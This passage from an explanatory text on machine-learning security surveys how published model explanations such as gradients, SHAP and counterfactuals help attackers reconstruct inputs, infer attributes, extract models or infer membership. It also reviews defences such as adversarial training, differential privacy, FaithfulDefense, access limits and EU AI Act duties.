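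Maps that multiply by the input may be especially revealing. Adebayo and colleagues could still see the bird from the input image in such maps after randomising much of the network. Grad-CAM maps show less detail, but Zhao and colleagues found that an attacker could reconstruct more with maps for several classes. When the target model returned no explanations, they improved their reconstructions by training a surrogate model to supply the maps.

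The average error doesn't always show how harmful a reconstruction is. A blurred face may have a large pixel-by-pixel error and still be recognisable. A reconstruction that gets a large background right can have a low average error while revealing nothing about the person. For a table, the average error might be large even though the attacker has exactly recovered one sensitive column, such as a diagnosis.

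Some attackers want only one such column. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred attributes such as race and sex from importance scores, using four datasets and four types of classifier. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack worked better with explanations than with predictions, even when the owner had left the sensitive column out of the model. Combining predictions with explanations didn't reliably improve the attack.

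Leaving out a column doesn't remove its correlations with the others. Suppose a model never receives applicants' sex, but uses occupation and working hours, which differ on average between men and women. The importance scores for those two columns will also differ, and an attacker with enough examples can learn to guess an applicant's sex from them. The accuracy of these guesses has to be compared with what the attacker could achieve without the scores. If 70% of the applicants are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, so an attacker who is right 72% of the time has learned very little from the explanations.

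## How much feature information helps an attacker, and what defenders can do

The attacks on predictions, training data and secret models suggest an argument against publishing explanations. It has three premises:

1. An explanation shows which input elements have leverage, meaning a large effect on the output.
2. The attacker could not learn this as cheaply in another way.
3. The attacker can change those elements at an acceptable cost.

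If all three hold, a service that explains its predictions makes itself easier to attack. Pachl and colleagues accept much of this argument. They surveyed work up to March 2024 and concluded that explanations make privacy attacks more efficient and let attackers succeed with less prior knowledge, but they still think the benefits are too large to give up.

The first premise is only roughly true, because importance scores can miss redundant elements or give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change. But an attacker who can test each change on the model will catch many of these mistakes.

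What an attacker gains from an explanation depends on the access they already have. An attacker with the weights can compute every gradient and every removal score, so they learn nothing new from a published explanation. A black-box attacker has to get this information by querying the model. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a service that returns gradients saves hundreds of queries for an attacker who only wants a wrong label. Such a service also supplies the full gradient for a 224 × 224 colour photograph in one query. Estimating it one number at a time would take about 150,000, though few attackers would do it that way.

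Explanations that the service computes by removing input elements also save the attacker queries. If LIME runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of an input, an attacker who requests one explanation gets a summary of all 1,000 runs. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker could compute the same explanation without requesting it, but they would have to query the model 1,000 times.

An explanation shows how much each column affects the output, but not how hard the column is to fake. That difficulty matters only to attackers who must alter a real input. It matters a great deal for malware, where Severi and colleagues found only 17 of 2,351 columns that they could set separately in arbitrary Windows files. In credit, the loan model from the previous section has weights of 3 on income, −2 on debt and 0.5 on years in work. An applicant with a score of −0.15 can get the loan by overstating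 either income by 0.07 or years in work by 0.4. If the bank checks payslips but takes people's word for how long they have worked, the applicant will lie about years in work, even though that column has the smallest weight.

Someone who wants to copy the model can usually submit invented applicants, so this cost doesn't protect the bank from model extraction.

### Measuring the marginal advantage

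The success of an attack that uses an explanation doesn't tell us how much the explanation helped. The marginal advantage is the attack's performance with the explanation minus its performance without it, with everything else fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

Here M is the measure of success, o is the prediction the attacker sees, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries. Suppose an older attack produces a copy that agrees with the original model 80% of the time, and a new attack that uses explanations and twice as many queries reaches 88%. If the new attack reaches 86% without the explanations, the marginal advantage of the explanations is 2 percentage points, not 8.

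An experiment by Yan and colleagues comes close to isolating how much explanations help an attacker. They trained surrogates with the same design on predictions alone and on predictions plus explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that the explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. The gain on digits was probably small because predictions alone already teach a surrogate most of what it needs for that task. On graphs, such as the structures of molecules, a surrogate built by Ma and colleagues' attack agreed with its target up to 11.59 percentage points more often than one extracted from predictions alone, but the gain varied with the network and the explanation method.

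Other comparisons change several things at once. Liu and colleagues also queried the model in a new way, EG-Booster makes extra attempts, and the gradients in Milli and colleagues' comparison contained far more numbers than the predictions did.

Shirian and Vadaei used a random control, the shuffled importance map, which is unusual. They also ruled out extra computation as the cause of their attack's gain. When they removed one of the attack's 50 steps to offset the computation needed for the map, the success rates stayed the same. Importance guidance helped with all four attack objectives they tried.

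Comparing one attack with and without its explanation can mislead a defender, even if everything else is perfectly matched, because a real attacker who lost the explanation would switch to a different attack. For example, ℓ₁-APGD beats Shirian and Vadaei's attack without using a map. A service that is deciding whether to publish explanations should therefore compare the best attack that uses them with the best attack that doesn't. Shirian and Vadaei's attacker had the weights and could compute importance scores itself, so their experiment measures how much using the scores helps an attacker but not how much being given them does.

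### Adversarial training and sparse gradient maps

Adversarial training is meant to make feature information less useful to an attacker, without hiding it, by reducing the effect of small changes to the input. It also tends to make the network's gradient maps sparse, with a few strong pixels and many close to zero.

To see why, let g be the gradient of a linear score. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can lower the score by at most

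ε × Σ |gᵢ|

Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. Suppose the pixel x₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and x₂ is 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give every cat a score of 1 and every dog a score of −1. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours (0.8, 0.4), where that sum is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 instead of 1. Adversarial training favours (1, 0), because its absolute weights add up to 1 instead of 1.2, and the gradient map then shows one pixel instead of two.

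Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective combines the ordinary error, a penalty for how far an attack of size ε can move the score, and weight decay. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. The trained networks (strictly, a subsequence of them) then approach a classifier f with the lowest possible expected error. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

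average of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α × complexity

The average is over the data, the complexity measure comes from weight decay, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. So among equally good classifiers, this kind of training selects one with small gradients, and the sum of absolute values favours gradients with many zeros.

The theorem doesn't cover large values of ε or the deeper networks used in practice, and its objective matches the original form of adversarial training only for particular loss functions. Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured gradients in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Training against larger attacks gave smaller gradients and a higher share of gradient entries below a given threshold. Shrinking every entry would also put more of them below a fixed threshold, but a measure that ignores overall size showed the same trend. Neither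 weight decay nor training against attacks with a limited Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares) had this effect on that measure. This fits the theory, because the corresponding penalty on the gradient doesn't favour zeros.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the drawbacks of adversarial training. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training first, then adversarial training. Sparsity is the Gini index of the gradient map, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of the total. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the class scores.

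| | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 89.9% / 79.9% | 90.9% / 80.5% | 96.3% / 70.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 9.5% / 67.7% | 4.8% / 54.3% | 1.6% / 12.2% |
| Sparsity | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Instability | 11.03 / 13.12 | 2.33 / 2.55 | 2.74 / 2.88 |

On ImageNette, the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 25 percentage points, and it still misclassified almost nine in ten attacked images. But Lunk and colleagues found that training against small attacks left accuracy about the same as ordinary training and still made the gradients sparser, though it gives less protection than training against large attacks.

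The rise in instability means that the map can change noticeably even when the class scores hardly move. Bhusal and colleagues reduced instability on Fashion-MNIST from 13.12 to 11.77 by blurring the activations after the network's first block during adversarial training, but it was still higher than with ordinary training. The 65 participants in a study also rated the resulting maps as more trustworthy, but people can trust a map that describes the network badly.

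A sparse gradient makes some attacks less effective and others more effective. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who can change both pixels by 0.1 lowers the cat's score by 0.12 with the weights (0.8, 0.4) and by 0.10 with (1, 0). But an attacker who can change only one pixel, by up to 0.5, lowers it by 0.4 with the first weights and by 0.5 with the second. Training against changes spread over the whole image can therefore leave a network more exposed to concentrated ones. Shirian and Vadaei's importance-guided attack succeeded on 18% to 55% of images, even though all ten networks they attacked had been trained for robustness. Adversarial training also doesn't keep the model secret, since a returned gradient of (1, 0) is still the full list of weights.

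### Coarser, noisier and private explanations

A service can also release less precise explanations. Instead of the gradient (3, −2, 0.5), the bank could say that income mattered most, followed by debt. An attacker can't calculate the weights from this ranking, but can still use it to choose which columns to try changing. Coarse scores may be nearly as useful as exact ones for that purpose. When Shirian and Vadaei smoothed their importance map, the attack kept roughly three quarters of its gain on the two CIFAR datasets and almost all of it on ImageNet.

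An attacker can reduce the effect of random noise by repeating the request and averaging the answers. If the noise in the weight on income has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 100 independent answers reduces it to 0.05. The service can prevent this by always returning the same noisy answer for the same input, though the attacker can then query many similar inputs. Noise can also distort a map without removing what the attacker needs. Oksuz and colleagues describe an extraction attack whose accuracy changed by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points when the defender altered the explanations.

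Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds however clever the attacker is. Its basic form requires that adding or removing one training record change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a privacy budget, not the size of an attack. If ε is 0.1 and a certain explanation appears with probability 0.50 when a patient's record is in the training data, its probability without the record must be at least about 0.45. An attacker who sees the explanation therefore learns very little about whether the record was there.

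Anything computed only from a differentially private model, including its gradients, keeps this guarantee. But if an explanation method also uses reference data, such as the records from which SHAP draws stand-ins, those records need separate protection. Private training also does not protect a customer whose Shapley values reveal their income, because the customer's application was never in the training data. Nor does it stop a competitor from copying the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu's group found that private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the predictions and the explanations.

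Some researchers add the randomness to the explanation instead. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private counterfactual explanations reduced the success of extraction almost to its level without counterfactuals. XRand randomises importance scores, and its developers tested it against attackers who, like Severi and colleagues, use the scores to choose a backdoor trigger. Nobody has shown that XRand also prevents extraction or membership inference.

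*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested lighter-weight defences against membership inference: clipping extreme scores, masking scores, and adding noise calibrated to the explanation's sensitivity. The tests covered 15 explanation methods on three image datasets, with an attack that uses only the explanation, not the predicted label or the model's confidence. The defences, which worked best in combination, reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

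These are good results for such simple changes, but the range is wide. If an attack beats guessing by 20 percentage points, a 46.5% reduction leaves an advantage of 10.7 points, while a 95% reduction leaves 1 point. The figures are for membership inference on images, so they are weak evidence about extraction or about tables of medical and financial data. The measures also lack the guarantee that differential privacy gives against an attacker who adapts to them. Ben Hmida and colleagues list sparsity among the properties behind leakage, so it would be worth checking whether the sparse maps of adversarially trained networks leak more or less than those of ordinary networks.

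### Choosing which true explanation to release

The defences above make explanations less accurate. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) instead propose releasing only true statements, chosen to reveal as little as possible to an attacker. Their method, FaithfulDefense, works for models made of if-then rules.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with an income below 5,000. If the bank tells a refused applicant this rule, an attacker learns the model's decision for everyone below that income. The bank could instead say that it refuses people with an income below 5,000 who are aged 20 or under. This is also true, but it reveals the decision for far fewer people. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that led to the refusal, even if it adds others.

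FaithfulDefense starts from the rule and adds a limited number of conditions that the applicant also meets, chosen to leave as few matching training records as possible. Suppose the income rule matches 200 records. If adding the age condition would leave 30 of them and adding "no savings" would leave 60, the method adds the age condition. Finding the best combination is hard in general, but adding the best condition at each step excludes at least about 63% as many records as the best combination would. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the bank reuses it, so the second applicant's request reveals nothing further.

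Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets against attackers with 2,000 queries each, allowing up to three extra conditions. With this method, surrogates on two of the datasets generally copied the model less well than when the bank released the full rule or added random conditions. Sometimes they did no better than surrogates trained without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. For comparison, 3% to 20% of the applicants whom the model would have approved matched a LIME explanation for a refusal, so LIME's explanations were not true of the model.

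The weak point is the definition of a faithful explanation. A 19-year-old who is told that the bank refuses people aged 20 or under who earn less than a certain amount may wait two years and apply again with the same income. The bank will refuse them again, because its rule doesn't consider age. Zhong and colleagues reply that the bank could have split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and another for everyone else, without changing any decision. This is correct, but it doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know what would have to change for the bank to accept them. An attacker wants to know the same thing, so an explanation that gives the attacker almost nothing may also give the applicant very little.

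Zhong and colleagues also accept that an attacker with enough queries can copy a model from its predictions alone, so their method can only slow the attacker down.

### Why withholding explanations is not enough

A service could withhold explanations or show them only to some people. Pachl and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much each group needs to know, and restricting detailed explanations to authorised staff. For example, a bank might show its auditors exact scores and its customers only the main reasons for a decision.

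Query limits also help against attacks that need many queries. But explanations reduce the number needed, and an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. Oksuz and colleagues point out that model extraction from counterfactual explanations can take so few queries that it looks like normal use.

If a defender withholds explanations but still releases predictions, attackers can derive their own explanations from the predictions, as Yan's and Zhao's groups did. Protecting only the predictions also fails, because attackers can still use the importance maps. Explanation-based membership attacks reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, a defence that disturbs the model's confidence scores.

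The right control therefore depends on how the attacker gets the explanation. The table follows the recommendations of Oksuz and colleagues.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| The service returns it | Release less detail, and limit queries per verified user |
| The attacker computes it from predictions | Make predictions less informative, and make surrogates harder to train |
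| It leaks from another customer's report | Encrypt reports, restrict access, log it, and delete old reports |
| The attacker has inside access | Restrict access to the weights and training records |
| The owner publishes a simplified model | Test it for leaks before release |

### What the law requires

Some organisations can't legally withhold explanations. Zhong and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring for individuals and many uses in recruitment and medicine. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a system played in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Neither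 article requires gradients or Shapley values, so a bank has some freedom to choose an explanation that reveals less about its model.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It mentions poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A provider therefore has to consider what attackers could learn from its explanations, as well as whether people can understand them.

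The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 15. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### Finding flaws before release

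The owner of a model can use importance scores and feature visualisations to look for the weaknesses an attacker would exploit. Pachl and colleagues recommend testing a system against known explanation-based attacks before release. Withholding explanations from the public doesn't hinder the owner's tests, because the owner has the weights and the training data. But it makes testing harder for outside researchers, who may find flaws the owner has missed.

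A bank could check how easily an applicant could falsify each column, starting with those that have a large effect on its decisions. It should check less important columns too, since falsifying years in work was the easiest way to cheat in the loan example. The bank could then ask for proof of employment, or retrain the model without that column and see how much accuracy it loses. For an image model, the owner can paste patterns suggested by feature visualisations into images, along with control patterns, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

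The owner can also fix the problems they find, which an outside attacker can't do. When Ribeiro and colleagues found that a text classifier relied on words such as "Posting", the remedy was to remove those words from the data and retrain the classifier. A malware-detection company could similarly look for harmless training files that share an unusual combination of values in influential columns, since an attacker may have planted that combination as a trigger.

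A search guided by importance scores will miss flaws that the scores don't show, such as two redundant columns that an attacker can change together. The owner should also run attacks that don't use the scores, including ℓ₁-APGD and ordinary gradient attacks, because an attacker will use whichever works best.
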